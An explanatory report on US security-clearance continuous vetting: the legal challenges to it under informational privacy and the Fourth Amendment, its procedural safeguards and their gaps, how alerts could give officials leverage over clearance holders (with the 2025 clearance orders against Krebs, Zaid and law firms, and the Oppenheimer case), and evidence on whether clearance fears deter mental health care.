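The employees objected to two parts of the check: a question about treatment or counselling for recent illegal drug use, and a form used to ask their landlords and references for any "adverse information" about matters such as the employees' finances, drinking and mental stability. They argued that both violated a constitutional right to avoid disclosing personal matters, known as informational privacy. A federal appeals court largely agreed.

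The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for six justices, assumed without deciding that the right exists and held that the background check did not violate it. Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but would have held that the Constitution contains no such right.

Alito gave two main reasons. First, the government has more latitude as an employer than when it regulates the public, so its questions must be reasonable but don't have to be necessary or as unintrusive as possible. Second, the Privacy Act, a 1974 law on government records, protects the answers from public disclosure. The same reasoning applied to the employees even though they worked for a contractor, because they did the same kind of work as civil servants; one, for example, was the lead troubleshooter for a $568 million space telescope.

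### From one check to permanent checking

Much of this reasoning also supports continuous vetting. The government still needs trustworthy staff after it has hired them, and according to a footnote in the opinion, an earlier check by Caltech would not reduce the government's interest in doing its own. The government has a stronger case for checking people who handle secrets than for checking scientists in non-sensitive jobs. And since it doesn't have to show that its methods are necessary, a clearance holder could not win just by proving that one search a year would work as well as constant ones.

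But the Court approved a much more limited practice than continuous vetting. Alito compared the questions to the standard background checks that millions of private employers use. Private employers can't normally search records of border crossings or the confidential reports that banks send to the Treasury, and few would keep checking an employee for a whole career. The footnote about a second check is weak support for an unlimited number of checks.

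The Privacy Act also offers less protection here. ODNI has exempted its own checking system from several of the act's requirements:

| Provision | What it normally requires | ODNI's checking system |
|---|---|---|
| Subsection (b) | The person's written consent before an agency discloses a record, with exceptions | Applies |
| Subsection (c)(3) | Telling people who ask which outside bodies received their records | Exempt |
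| Subsection (d) | Letting people see and correct their records | Exempt |
| Subsection (e)(1) | Keeping only information that is relevant and necessary | Exempt |
| Subsection (i)(1) | Criminal penalties for officials who wilfully break the disclosure rules | Applies |

The Court cited the rule on relevant and necessary information as one of the act's safeguards, so the exemption weakens the comparison with *Nelson*. But the Court was mainly concerned with public disclosure, and the rules against that still apply. The exemptions also don't cover every record, so a person who asks may receive part of a file.

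The Court also thought the risk of a data breach was no reason to strike down the checks, according to EPIC's *NASA v. Nelson*, a summary by a privacy group that supported the employees. A new plaintiff could cite the 2015 breach at the Office of Personnel Management, but would still have to overcome the Court's view that an employer may collect such information. An informational privacy challenge to the present record checks would probably fail.

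### The Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether continuous vetting violates it.

The government could argue that most of the checks are not searches. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that bank customers have no constitutional expectation of privacy in records kept by their bank, and the same reasoning could apply to credit reports. Arrests, lawsuits and border crossings are already in government records. Clearance holders have also consented to the checks.

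Even if the checks are searches, the government could argue that they are reasonable. In *National Treasury Employees Union v. Von Raab* (1989), the Supreme Court allowed the Customs Service to drug-test employees without a warrant or any suspicion about the individual when they were moving into jobs that involved guns or drug seizures.

A clearance holder could cite *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) in reply. The Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's phone location records from a phone company, because those records reveal so much about the person's life. Years of combined financial, travel and court data might be just as revealing, even if each record is harmless on its own.

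The clearance holder could also argue that the consent was not voluntary, since the government can't always make people give up a constitutional right in return for a job. *Von Raab* gives this argument some support too. The Customs Service also wanted to test staff who handled classified material, but its list of jobs included animal caretakers and baggage clerks. The Court was not convinced that all these people saw sensitive information and sent that part of the case back to a lower court.

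The government has the better argument for the current checks. *Carpenter* was a narrow decision about phone location data, and it left *Miller* in place. The case against the government would be much stronger if agencies began tracking clearance holders' phones or searching their personal devices.

### Protections and how they can fail

The Security Executive Agent's (2018) Directive 6 on continuous evaluation forbids agencies to take unfavourable action based solely on unverified information from the checks. Investigators must also make "reasonably exhaustive efforts" to confirm that a damaging record belongs to the person being checked.

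This is a good safeguard against mistaken identity, but it has gaps. An agency can still give weight to an unverified record if it has other grounds for its decision. The directive doesn't define unfavourable action, so the rule might not cover a suspension while officials establish the facts, or a delay in joining a new programme. The rule also applies only to information collected under the directive, which may exclude a complaint from a colleague.

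Before officials refuse a clearance because of an FBI criminal record, they must also give the person an opportunity to complete or challenge the record. They should allow a reasonable time for corrections. The FBI passes the challenge to the agency that supplied the entry, and that agency can take time to respond.

#### Privacy notices and "routine uses"

The Privacy Act requires agencies to publish a notice describing each system of records. The notice can include "routine uses", which are types of disclosure the agency may make without asking the person each time. ODNI's notice for its checking system lists 20.

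Some exceptions to the Privacy Act's protection are narrow, such as disclosures for audits, but others are very broad. If a record suggests that someone broke the law, ODNI may send it to police, regulators or a foreign government, subject to any limits stated on the questionnaires. It may also share records with state, local or foreign authorities deciding whether to hire someone or issue a licence, and with intelligence agencies for counterintelligence work. The Court in *Nelson* did not think exceptions of this kind made the Act's protection meaningless.

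Notices describe how the government may use people's data but give those people little control over it. ODNI has to invite comments on a change but can go ahead despite objections. ODNI's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2024) extended the system to people in non-sensitive positions and added periodic surveys that enrolled people and their supervisors fill in. Because a supervisor's impression is harder to verify than a debt, the exemption from the right to see and correct records could matter more as surveys become common.

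#### Relatives, friends and former staff

The checks can also collect information about people who never signed a release, such as a spouse who shares a loan. Under Directive 6, agencies may not keep this information unless it raises a national security concern, must be kept under another law, or is relevant to the clearance holder's case. The relevance exception is broad, since a spouse's debts or a friend's job with a foreign government could easily affect a clearance decision.

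Agencies must stop the automated checks when someone no longer needs eligibility, for instance after leaving government work. But the checks stop only if someone updates the system, and DCSA's trouble reaching people who have changed jobs suggests that some checks may continue longer than they should.

Agencies keep the results after the checks end, according to government record schedules. The FBI may also keep a person's fingerprints and go on comparing them with new ones. Under Executive Order 12968, clearance holders consent to requests for their financial and travel records for three years after their access ends, which gives investigators time to look into a suspected leak by someone who has left.

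#### Whistleblowers

A federal law, *50 USC 3341* (2019), forbids officials from using a clearance decision to punish someone for lawfully reporting wrongdoing, for example to an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog). Someone who suspects a reprisal can complain to the inspector general and may later be able to ask a panel of inspectors general from other agencies to review the case. The panel can recommend a remedy, but the agency head decides whether to accept it.

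The law doesn't protect people who give classified information to journalists. An agency can also defend itself by showing that it would have made the same decision if the person had reported nothing, and continuous vetting gives it more evidence to use. Suppose an analyst reports a misuse of funds, and a month later an automated check finds that she has an unpaid debt. The debt is a legitimate concern under the adjudicative guidelines, so even if officials would normally have overlooked it, she may struggle to prove that they acted because of her report.

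### Why courts rarely overturn a decision

The Navy refused a clearance to Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine facility, because of his criminal record and past drinking problems, and then dismissed him. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board, an administrative body, could not review the reasons for the refusal. It reasoned that deciding whom to trust with secrets involves predicting how people will behave, and that this judgement belongs to the executive branch unless Congress specifically says otherwise. Courts have since applied the same limit to themselves. They will usually consider whether an agency followed its own rules, but not whether its decision was right.

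The law is less clear when a person claims that the decision violated the Constitution. Singh's *National Security or Nothing to See?* describes the case of Jason Lee, an FBI agent of Chinese heritage who lost his Top Secret clearance after failing a polygraph. Lee had earlier been a confidential source exposing the FBI's polygraph practices, and he claimed that the revocation was retaliation and discrimination. In 2024, a federal appeals court affirmed the dismissal of his lawsuit. More recent rulings on presidential revocations suggest that courts may defer less when a president uses clearances to punish people, according to Open Casebook, a site for law school teaching materials.

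### The repealed review

An earlier version of the U.S. Code required each agency's inspector general to review the agency's automated checks at least once for "effectiveness and fairness". The inspectors general were to use standards set by the Director of National Intelligence and send their results to the Director, who would use them to assess the checks across the government.

Congress repealed this requirement in the defence act for fiscal year 2024, which became law in December 2023. The reason for the repeal is unclear. Inspectors general may still carry out such reviews.

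The EPA Office of Inspector General (2024) found that the Environmental Protection Agency had met every milestone so far to implement the programme "fairly and effectively". Meeting milestones shows that an agency has set up the checks on time, but it is weak evidence that officials treat people fairly after an alert.

The inspector general for the Department of Homeland Security reviewed the department's progress instead, partly because of the repeal. The review found that delays in government IT systems were holding the department back, as Federal News Network also reported. The inspector general called the review a snapshot and did not verify everything officials said they had done. Biometric Update's *DHS's personnel vetting, clearance process still plagued by problems* reports that unnamed counterintelligence officials worried that serious faults in the vetting system could go unnoticed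 without mandatory reviews. One said it might now be up to Congress or "maybe even whistleblowers" to find them.

### Proposals for reform

GAO has been asking for better measurement the longest, starting in 2017, when it recommended that ODNI develop performance measures for continuous evaluation. ODNI agreed but later said it would not act until the programme was fully in place, and GAO warned in 2021 that Congress might need to step in. Ideally, agencies would publish how many alerts were wrong, how many led to suspensions and revocations, and how long people waited.

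Officials could reasonably object to publishing the rules that trigger an alert, or figures for a small unit, because these could show foreign intelligence services what the checks tend to miss. Annual totals for several million people would reveal much less. The U.S. Code already requires the Security Executive Agent to report publicly every quarter on agencies' requests to change the vetting rules, but those reports don't cover what happens to individuals.

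Congress could provide one form of independent review by restoring the inspectors general's duty, which would meet the concerns of the officials who criticised its repeal. Inspectors general can examine classified files without making them public, so the main objections are the cost and the burden on security offices that are already behind.

Congress or the courts could also make it easier for people to bring constitutional claims, as Goldberg (2022) argues they should in *Security Clearance Decisions and Constitutional Rights*. The usual objection, from *Egan*, is that judges are poorly placed to predict who will betray secrets and that a trial could expose sources. But a judge could decide whether an agency punished someone for their speech or religion without making that prediction. Protecting the evidence would still be difficult, because the agency's real reason might be classified.

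A deadline for resolving suspensions would help people waiting without access and sometimes without pay. The U.S. Code sets goals for how quickly agencies should decide on clearances, and it requires a policy on online portals where applicants can follow their cases. It is unclear whether any official body has proposed a firm deadline for suspensions.

There is a strong security objection to a firm limit on the length of suspensions. DCSA suspends some clearances to deal with a problem before it grows, and an investigation may depend on a slow criminal case or on records from abroad. Restoring access automatically after six months could let a spy back in before the investigation finished, while ending the clearance automatically could end an innocent person's career because of a backlog. A safer rule would require a senior official to review the case and explain the delay, or would restore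 the person's pay while keeping them away from classified material.

Clearance holders could also receive a log of everyone who has opened their file, which would help them detect snooping by a hostile manager. It is again unclear whether anyone is campaigning for this. ODNI already monitors and audits access to its system, so part of the necessary record exists. But if the log showed that counterintelligence officers had suddenly opened the file, a real spy would know to destroy evidence or flee. Agencies could avoid this by showing the log to an inspector general instead, or by giving it to the clearance holder only after a long delay and with any open investigation left out.

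## How does continuous vetting change the state's leverage over a clearance holder?

The government has always had leverage over the many cleared workers who can't do their jobs without a clearance. Under continuous vetting, officials learn about problems sooner and have more chances to act, though losing a clearance is no worse than before. Continuous vetting could also protect people from arbitrary treatment. President Trump's clearance orders of 2025 show that a government can punish people without any alert from the vetting system.

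### The same person under both systems

A hypothetical software engineer receives a Secret clearance and keeps it for ten years. He has four minor problems in that time and reports none of them.

| Year | What happens | Periodic reinvestigation in year ten | Continuous vetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | He falls behind on a credit card, then pays it off the next year | Officials see an old debt that he has repaid | Officials get an alert while he still owes the money |
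| 4 | A neighbour sues him over a fence, and the court dismisses the case | Officials see a closed case, if they notice it at all | Officials get an alert while the case is open |
| 6 | He forgets to report a weekend in Mexico | Officials may learn of it only if he lists it on his form | Officials get an alert and find no matching report |
| 8 | Police arrest him for drunk driving, and prosecutors drop the charge | Officials see one arrest from two years ago | Officials may get an alert within days |

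Under the old system, the clearance holder would face one review, at a time he could roughly predict, unless someone reported him earlier. Under continuous vetting, he could face four reviews at unpredictable times, and he would also have to update his questionnaire every five years.

The timing affects how his record looks, because older problems usually count for less. By year ten he can show seven years of paid bills, but in year two he can only promise to pay them. But a reviewer in year ten would also see all four problems together, along with his failure to report them, and might conclude that he ignores rules. He would probably keep his clearance under either system, but under continuous vetting his job would depend on an official's judgement more often.

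### More occasions to open a case

Suppose that a share *p* of clearance holders draws at least one alert each year. If everyone has the same chance, and an alert in one year makes an alert in another neither more nor less likely, a person's chance of at least one alert in *n* years is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The term in brackets is the chance of a year without an alert. Raising it to the power *n* gives the chance of *n* years without one, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of at least one alert.

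The true value of *p* is unknown. DCSA's 2021 figures imply about 0.4% or 1.6%, but the agency checks more records now. The 5% in the last row is an assumption.

| Share of people with an alert each year | Chance of at least one in five years | Chance of at least one in ten years | People with an alert each year in a team of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 2% | 4% | About 1 |
| 1.6% | 8% | 15% | About 3 |
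| 5% | 23% | 40% | 10 |

If 5% of clearance holders draw an alert in a normal year, a manager of 200 cleared people can expect alerts on ten of them, even if none is disloyal.

The independence assumption probably makes the five- and ten-year figures too high, because the same people, such as those with money trouble, may draw alerts year after year. Suppose that a tenth of the team has a 50% chance of an alert each year and everyone else has no chance. The average would still be 5%, or ten people with alerts a year, but only about 10% of the team would draw one within ten years, instead of 40%.

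Each alert gives an official a legitimate reason to look at the person's file and ask questions, even though an alert is not a ground for revocation and most alerts probably come to nothing.

### Choosing which alerts to pursue

Under Security Executive Agent Directive 6, the agency that sponsors a person's clearance receives the results of the automated checks and decides whether they are serious enough to investigate further. The agency must also share relevant concerns with insider threat, counterintelligence or law enforcement officials, and with any other agency the person works for. A decision to pursue an alert can therefore have consequences for the person outside the vetting process.

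An official who wanted to punish someone could do it by choosing which real alerts to pursue. Suppose ten people on the team of 200 draw alerts about similar debts. The official could send nine of them a routine request for an explanation and open a full investigation into the tenth, who has criticised the project. Each decision might look reasonable on its own. To show that the agency had singled them out, the tenth person would need to know how it treated the other nine, but would have no right to see those files.

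The official could also choose when to act on a problem. An agency might accept a clearance holder's explanation for a late tax return in March, then reopen the matter in September after the holder objects to a decision at work.

This kind of abuse is probably harder at DCSA, where analysts handle alerts for millions of people and are unlikely to know about a dispute in one team. It would be easier in a small agency that does its own vetting, where the head of security may know both the critic and the manager being criticised.

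### Catching people who forget to report

Clearance holders have to report so many kinds of events that even careful people will forget some. Suppose a researcher has 30 reportable events over ten years, mostly trips abroad, and a 3% chance of forgetting each one. The chance that she forgets at least one is 1 − 0.97^30, or about 60%. (These numbers are invented.)

Automated checks make these omissions easier to catch, because officials can compare her reports with travel, credit and court records as they arrive. An unreported weekend abroad, even a harmless one, can then raise doubts about her honesty. Adjudicators are supposed to distinguish an honest mistake from deliberate concealment, but to do so they must judge her intent, and an official who already distrusts her may judge it harshly.

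Continuous vetting could give the government leverage over nearly everyone with a long career and many foreign contacts, because when many people break a rule by accident, officials can choose whom to enforce it against.

### Harm before any finding

An open case can harm a clearance holder even if it is resolved in their favour. Jamison reported that contractors' staff have been unable to change jobs or programmes while an alert was unresolved. A suspension can also cost people their pay.

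Imagine a physicist whose contract ends in three months. Her employer wants to move her to a new programme, but an open alert prevents the move. DCSA closes the alert in her favour after five months, but by then her employer has given the place to someone else. No official has found anything wrong with her, and she has no decision to appeal.

Even with a weak case, an official could put pressure on a clearance holder, because the official only has to keep the matter open, not persuade an adjudicator. A person with a mortgage and no unclassified work to fall back on might drop a complaint to get the case closed. Backlogs make this pressure easier to hide, since a deliberate delay looks much like an ordinary one.

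### Not knowing what the file contains

People under continuous vetting can't see most of what the checks collect. ODNI has exempted its checking system from the right to see and correct records, and banks' reports of suspicious transactions are confidential. If a supervisor hints that "something has come up", the person can't easily tell whether it's a serious matter, a mistake or a bluff. They may also not be able to gather documents in their defence, because they don't know what they need to explain.

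This matters most before an agency has to give its reasons. Someone who resigns or withdraws from a programme then, to avoid an investigation, may never learn what the evidence was.

### How continuous vetting could reduce leverage

In one respect, the old system of periodic reinvestigation gave officials more occasions to act, because everyone who stayed in a cleared job eventually faced a reinvestigation, even if nothing had gone wrong. If 5% of people draw an alert each year under continuous vetting, 60% would go ten years without one, and investigators might not look closely at them in that time, except to ask about their updated forms. Under the old system, officials could also reopen a case between reinvestigations if someone reported a problem, so they have always had some choice over timing.

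The old interviews with Top Secret holders' colleagues and neighbours could also be abused. A jealous colleague or former spouse could put a damaging opinion in the file, and the clearance holder might struggle to disprove it. A court record or credit report is easier to check. Automated checks also apply the same preset rules to everyone they cover, so a debt above the threshold should produce an alert whether the holder supports or criticises the agency's leadership.

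Directive 6 supports this uniformity. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center, part of ODNI, sets standards for which sources agencies check and how often, and it is supposed to assess periodically whether agencies comply. An electronic system can also record when an alert arrived and who closed or reopened it. In the late tax return example, such a record could help the employee show that officials dropped the matter in March and returned to it only after the objection in September.

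But rules and records restrain officials only if someone independent examines them. The government doesn't publish how it treats similar alerts, and inspectors general no longer have a legal duty to review the checks for fairness. Uniform rules also govern which records produce an alert, but officials exercise much of their discretion after the alert.

Early notice is a stronger argument for continuous vetting. Someone who owes $4,000 in year two may be able to repay it within months. If nobody asks about the debt until year ten, it could have grown to $30,000, and the person could have spent years hiding it. A hidden problem also gives leverage to anyone who discovers it, including a foreign intelligence officer or a hostile supervisor. Once the person has reported the debt and an adjudicator has accepted the repayment plan, a threat to expose it has much less force.

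This benefit depends on how officials respond to reported problems. The checks could make people safer if those who report a problem promptly usually keep their clearance and their place on a programme. But if even a minor report leads to months of uncertainty, people have more reason to hide problems and hope that no record appears.

Defenders of the checks could also argue that a government determined to punish someone will do so with or without an alert. President Trump's 2025 orders are a good test of that argument.

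### Chris Krebs and his colleagues

Chris Krebs directed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US elections from hacking. Trump fired him in 2020 after he said the presidential election had no technological problems, according to The Record's *Trump orders probe of former CISA Director Chris Krebs over alleged censorship*. By 2025, Krebs was an executive at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company.

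On 9 April 2025, Trump ordered agencies to revoke any clearance Chris Krebs held and to investigate his conduct in government. The order also suspended clearances held by people at organisations associated with him, including SentinelOne, pending a review of whether those clearances were in the national interest, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Addresses Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship* (2025). The memorandum, as quoted in the Benton Institute's *Addressing Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship*, told agencies to act "consistent with existing law", but Trump had already decided the outcome for Krebs.

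Trump took similar action that day against Miles Taylor, a former Homeland Security official who had criticised him. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Addresses Risks Associated with Miles Taylor* (2025) describes suspending Taylor's clearance and the clearances of people at organisations associated with him, including the University of Pennsylvania.

The colleagues are especially relevant to leverage because their clearances were suspended over their connection to Krebs or Taylor, not over anything in their own records. SentinelOne said in *An Official Statement in Response to the April 9, 2025 Executive Order* (2025) that fewer than ten of its employees held clearances and that it would cooperate with any review. According to SecurityWeek, Krebs left the company about a week after the order was issued so that he could fight it. It is unclear whether officials ever completed the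 review of his colleagues' clearances.

An employer in this position has a reason to part ways with the person the government dislikes, even if it thinks the order is unjust. SentinelOne had few clearances to lose, but a company that mainly did classified work would have been under far more pressure.

### Mark Zaid

Mark Zaid is a lawyer who represents whistleblowers and other people in disputes with the government. One client was the intelligence official whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment, according to the Knight Institute's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026). Zaid needs a clearance because some of his cases involve classified information.

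In March 2025, Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of Zaid and others, including Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Hillary Clinton. Zaid sued in May. His lawyer, Abbe Lowell, later told an appeals court that Zaid had received no notice, investigation, interview or chance to appeal, as reported in Law & Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit*.

On 23 December 2025, District Judge Amir Ali barred the government from enforcing the order against Zaid while the lawsuit continues. The government argued that courts can't review a decision to revoke a clearance. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, Ali held that he could review how the government had revoked Zaid's clearance without judging whether Zaid was a security risk. He found that the government had probably retaliated against Zaid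 for representing his clients, denied him due process and interfered with his clients' right to choose their lawyer.

The government restored the clearance and appealed. But in January 2026 it left open the possibility that intelligence agencies would revoke the clearance again for new reasons, according to Law360's *ZAID v. EXECUTIVE OFFICE OF THE PRESIDENT et al*. An alert could supply such a reason. If Zaid had an unpaid tax bill, for example, an agency could open an individual case with notice and a chance to reply, and he would find it harder to prove retaliation. There is no sign that any agency has done this.

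### The law firms

Trump also signed orders in March and April 2025 against several law firms because of lawyers they had hired and clients they had represented. The firms included Perkins Coie, which had represented Clinton's 2016 campaign, and WilmerHale, the former firm of Robert Mueller, who investigated Russian interference in that election. The orders suspended employees' clearances, restricted their access to federal buildings and threatened the government contracts of the firms' clients.

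Perkins Coie, WilmerHale, Jenner & Block and Susman Godfrey sued over Trump's executive orders against them, and four district judges ruled in their favour. Nine other firms made deals with the White House to avoid such orders and promised free legal work worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to CBS News' *Justice Department moves to drop defense of Trump's executive orders*. Trump withdrew an order against Paul Weiss after it pledged $40 million of free legal work for causes he supported.

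The deals are good evidence that a government can get concessions from people and companies before anyone has established wrongdoing. They are weaker evidence of the leverage that clearances alone provide, because the orders also threatened the firms' clients and access to buildings. A large firm with few cleared lawyers probably worried more about losing clients than losing clearances.

In March 2026, the Justice Department moved to drop its appeals in the law firms' cases, then changed its mind the next day. It gave no explanation, according to CBS News' *DOJ asks appeals court to restore Trump's executive orders targeting law firms*. Three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington heard the law firms' cases and Zaid's on 14 May.

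At the hearing, the government's lawyer, Abhishek Kambli, said the president could revoke a clearance because of someone's race or religion, or because they refused to pay a $1 million bribe, and that courts could not review the decision (Foretek 2026, *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*). When one judge asked whether a Democratic president could take clearances away from every lawyer who represented a Republican, Kambli said courts could not review that either, and that the remedies were impeachment, elections and new laws (Law & Crime, *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders*).

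Paul Clement, who represented the firms, replied that Trump had bypassed the careful 13-step analysis officials normally carry out, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges* (2026). He was probably referring to the thirteen adjudicative guidelines. He also told the court that lawyers can't represent their clients properly if they fear reprisals, according to the Associated Press' *Law firms urge appeals court to keep blocking Trump's sanctions against them* (2026).

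The appeals court had apparently not ruled by 19 November 2026. Clement said that day that the case could go to the Supreme Court, particularly if the appeals judges were divided (Simson, 2026, *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court*). The lower courts' orders have so far protected Zaid and the four firms.

### Does a government need an alert?

The 2025 orders show that a president can take away clearances without an alert from continuous vetting. Trump acted openly against Krebs, Zaid and the firms. The orders against Krebs and the firms cited past conduct or associations, while the one that covered Zaid gave no individual reason for including him. None of them relied on a new debt or arrest, which continuous vetting is meant to detect.

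But skipping the usual process also made the orders easier to challenge. Ali could hear Zaid's case because Zaid objected to the lack of individual review. An official who cited a real debt and followed every step would leave much less evidence of a motive, and under *Egan* courts are reluctant to question an agency's judgement of the risk.

Most officials also lack the president's power to order a revocation. A security chief who wants to silence a researcher has to use the ordinary procedures, and can use an alert to start them. Continuous vetting therefore probably adds little to what a president can do in public and more to what a lower-ranking official could do quietly.

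The appeals could change this. If the government wins, future presidents may be able to revoke clearances for any reason, without needing a pretext. If Zaid wins because he had no individual process, agencies will have to provide one, which is a real protection. But it would also make an alert more useful to an official looking for an acceptable reason to revoke a clearance.

In July 2026, a divided federal appeals court upheld an order requiring the CIA and ODNI to let fired intelligence officers appeal their dismissals, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*. The agencies had fired the officers because of their work on diversity and accessibility. The government has asked the full court to review the decision. The ruling concerns dismissals, not clearances, but it suggests that internal rules can restrain even intelligence agencies if judges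 are willing to enforce them.

### Robert Oppenheimer's file

The 1954 case against the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer shows how officials can use an old file after they turn against someone. Oppenheimer led the laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the first atomic bombs. The FBI opened a file on him in 1941 because of his links to communists, and Army security officers watched him during the war.

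Oppenheimer's file contained a real problem. In 1943, he told security officers that someone had been looking for ways to pass information to the Soviet Union, but he gave a false account and at first refused to name the friend who had approached him. Officials knew this and kept him in his job. In 1947, the new Atomic Energy Commission reviewed the file and let him keep his clearance.

Two years later, Oppenheimer chaired a committee of scientists that advised the commission against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. This made him powerful enemies, including Lewis Strauss, who became the commission's chairman in 1953. That November, William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Borden relied largely on old information. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets, and the commission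 suspended his clearance in December.

The hearing took place in April and May 1954. The three board members had studied the FBI's file beforehand, but Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see all of it. The FBI also listened to his conversations with the lawyers. The board found that he was loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commission agreed by four votes to one on 29 June, the day before his consulting contract was due to expire.

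The commission denied that it was punishing Oppenheimer for his advice. Its majority cited defects in his character and his continued association with communists, and he had lied to security officers. But most of the evidence was more than ten years old, and officials had cleared him in 1947 despite it. His advice on the hydrogen bomb and the arrival of officials hostile to him better explain why the same facts became disqualifying. In 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision because the commission had broken its own rules.

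Oppenheimer's case weakens the argument that a problem can no longer be used against a clearance holder once officials have resolved it. It also shows that a hearing gives limited protection if one side controls the file. Continuous vetting could make such a file easier to build and search, since software can collect many years of records at little cost.

The Oppenheimer case is only partly comparable. The FBI used wiretaps and informants to collect information on his politics and friendships, whereas today's routine checks mainly cover matters such as debts, arrests and travel. Current guidelines also tell adjudicators to consider how long ago something happened. The case took place 64 years before Trusted Workforce 2.0 began, which supports the view that a government can find grounds against an unwelcome adviser without automated checks.

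### Has an official used an alert as a pretext?

None of the documented cases here involves an official using a continuous vetting alert as a pretext or reprisal. The actions against Krebs, Zaid and the law firms didn't depend on alerts, and Oppenheimer's case predates continuous vetting. Jason Lee, the FBI agent who claimed that his revocation was retaliation, lost his clearance after a polygraph.

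The lack of known reprisals through continuous vetting is weak evidence that none have happened. People may not know that an alert started their case, and if they resign early, there is no decision to review. Complaints to inspectors general are often confidential. Audits of continuous vetting have mostly examined enrolment, schedules and data quality, so they were unlikely to find reprisals.

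## Do people change what they say and do when they are vetted continuously?

Cleared people might grow cautious just because they know about the checks, even if no official ever uses an alert against them. They might pay their debts sooner, which is what the programme is for. They might also avoid seeing a therapist, talking to a foreign colleague or arguing with a manager.

No published study appears to have measured whether continuous vetting itself changes what people say and do. RAND (2019) examined continuous evaluation, but focused on how to detect insider threats, not on how everyone else behaves.

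The most direct evidence is the advice lawyers give their clients. Daniel Meyer, who represents clearance holders, told Military Times (2023) that he advises them to keep their credit card debt to $12,000, and advises people in intelligence agencies to carry no short-term debt. He also tells clients to keep intimate pictures off the internet and to post less on dating apps. But this is one lawyer's advice, and nobody knows how many people follow it.

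### Avoiding mental health care

The closest evidence from a large sample concerns service members who avoid help because they fear for their clearance. *Mental Health and Help-Seeking in the U.S. Military* (Ho, Hesse and colleagues, 2018) analysed a Defense Department survey from February 2016. Of the 66,280 active-duty members sampled, 14,088 responded, a weighted response rate of 23%. Among those who had attempted suicide or thought about it since joining, 43.3% had told nobody, and 30.4% had never considered telling anyone.

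Of the people with suicidal thoughts or attempts who had never considered talking to anyone, 58.0% said they feared for their career and 41.9% worried about their security clearance (they could choose several reasons). These figures imply that about one in eight of all those with suicidal thoughts or attempts never considered talking to anyone and gave the clearance as a reason.

The survey can't show how many would have sought help if they hadn't been worried about their clearance. About half of the same group said they would think less of themselves if they couldn't cope alone. Fear for careers was also common among people who did talk to someone. When asked on a five-point scale whether career damage keeps people from seeking care, they averaged 3.73, compared with 3.93 for those who never considered seeking it.

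The survey is also old. It took place nine months before the government revised the mental health question on the SF-86 in November 2016, and before most service members came under automated checks. The Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2015) reports that Defense Department researchers had warned in 2015 that the original question might discourage applicants from getting treatment.

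*Barriers to Care* (2020), a fact sheet from the Psychological Health Center of Excellence, reports that 24% of service members with symptoms skipped treatment because of their clearance. The figure comes from a 2015 survey that Meadows, Engel and colleagues reported for RAND in *2015 Department of Defense Health Related Behaviors Survey (HRBS)* (2018). That description of the group is probably too broad. According to Health.mil's *Barriers to Care*, the researchers asked for reasons only from people who felt they needed treatment and had not had any in the past year. The most common reason was wanting to handle the problem on their own.

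### How often does care cost someone a clearance?

Official data suggest that people greatly overestimate the risk. DCSA reviewed its clearance decisions from 2012 to 2023 and published the counts in a fact sheet, DCSA (2024):

| Decisions, 2012–2023 | Number | Share of those with a psychological concern |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 7,707,459 | – |
| Involved a psychological concern | 142,336 | 100% |
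| Refused or revoked on psychological and other grounds | 1,165 | 0.8% |
| Psychological grounds alone | 178 | 0.1% |

According to DCSA, nobody in the last two rows lost or failed to get a clearance solely for seeking care. The usual problem was ignoring medical advice or going without treatment they clearly needed.

The counts may not be consistent over time. DVIDS, a military news service, reported 62 cases on psychological grounds alone among 5.4 million decisions from 2012 to 2020. If the later total of 178 used the same definition, another 116 cases followed in about three years, and the rate rose more than fourfold. The definition probably changed, because the 62 were refusals and revocations, while DCSA's *Behavioral mental health treatment not an automatic disqualifier for security clearance* (2025) describes the 178 as people who received a statement of reasons or a letter of determination.

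Counting only final decisions also leaves out the harm done earlier. *Improving Mental Health Reporting Practices in Between Personnel Security Investigations* (Jaros, Tadle and colleagues, 2017) studied 295,674 incident reports that Defense Department security managers filed between October 2009 and September 2015. About 6% concerned psychological conditions. Managers suspended access in 31% of these cases, compared with 25% of the others. That is roughly 5,500 suspensions in psychological cases over six years, far more than the number of people who eventually lost a clearance on these grounds. Among cases with a recorded outcome, 37% of the psychological ones ended favourably, compared with 55% of the rest.

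Most of the psychological reports were about suicide attempts, suicidal thoughts or depression, so they don't show that seeing a counsellor is risky. Jaros and colleagues found that the cases that ended well were more likely to mention treatment. But a service member could reasonably fear that a crisis will be reported to the security office and lead to a suspension.

Continuous vetting shouldn't add much to this risk, because it doesn't automatically check medical records. Clearance holders have to report hospital stays, court-ordered care, certain diagnoses, and conditions they think could impair their judgement, but not ordinary counselling.

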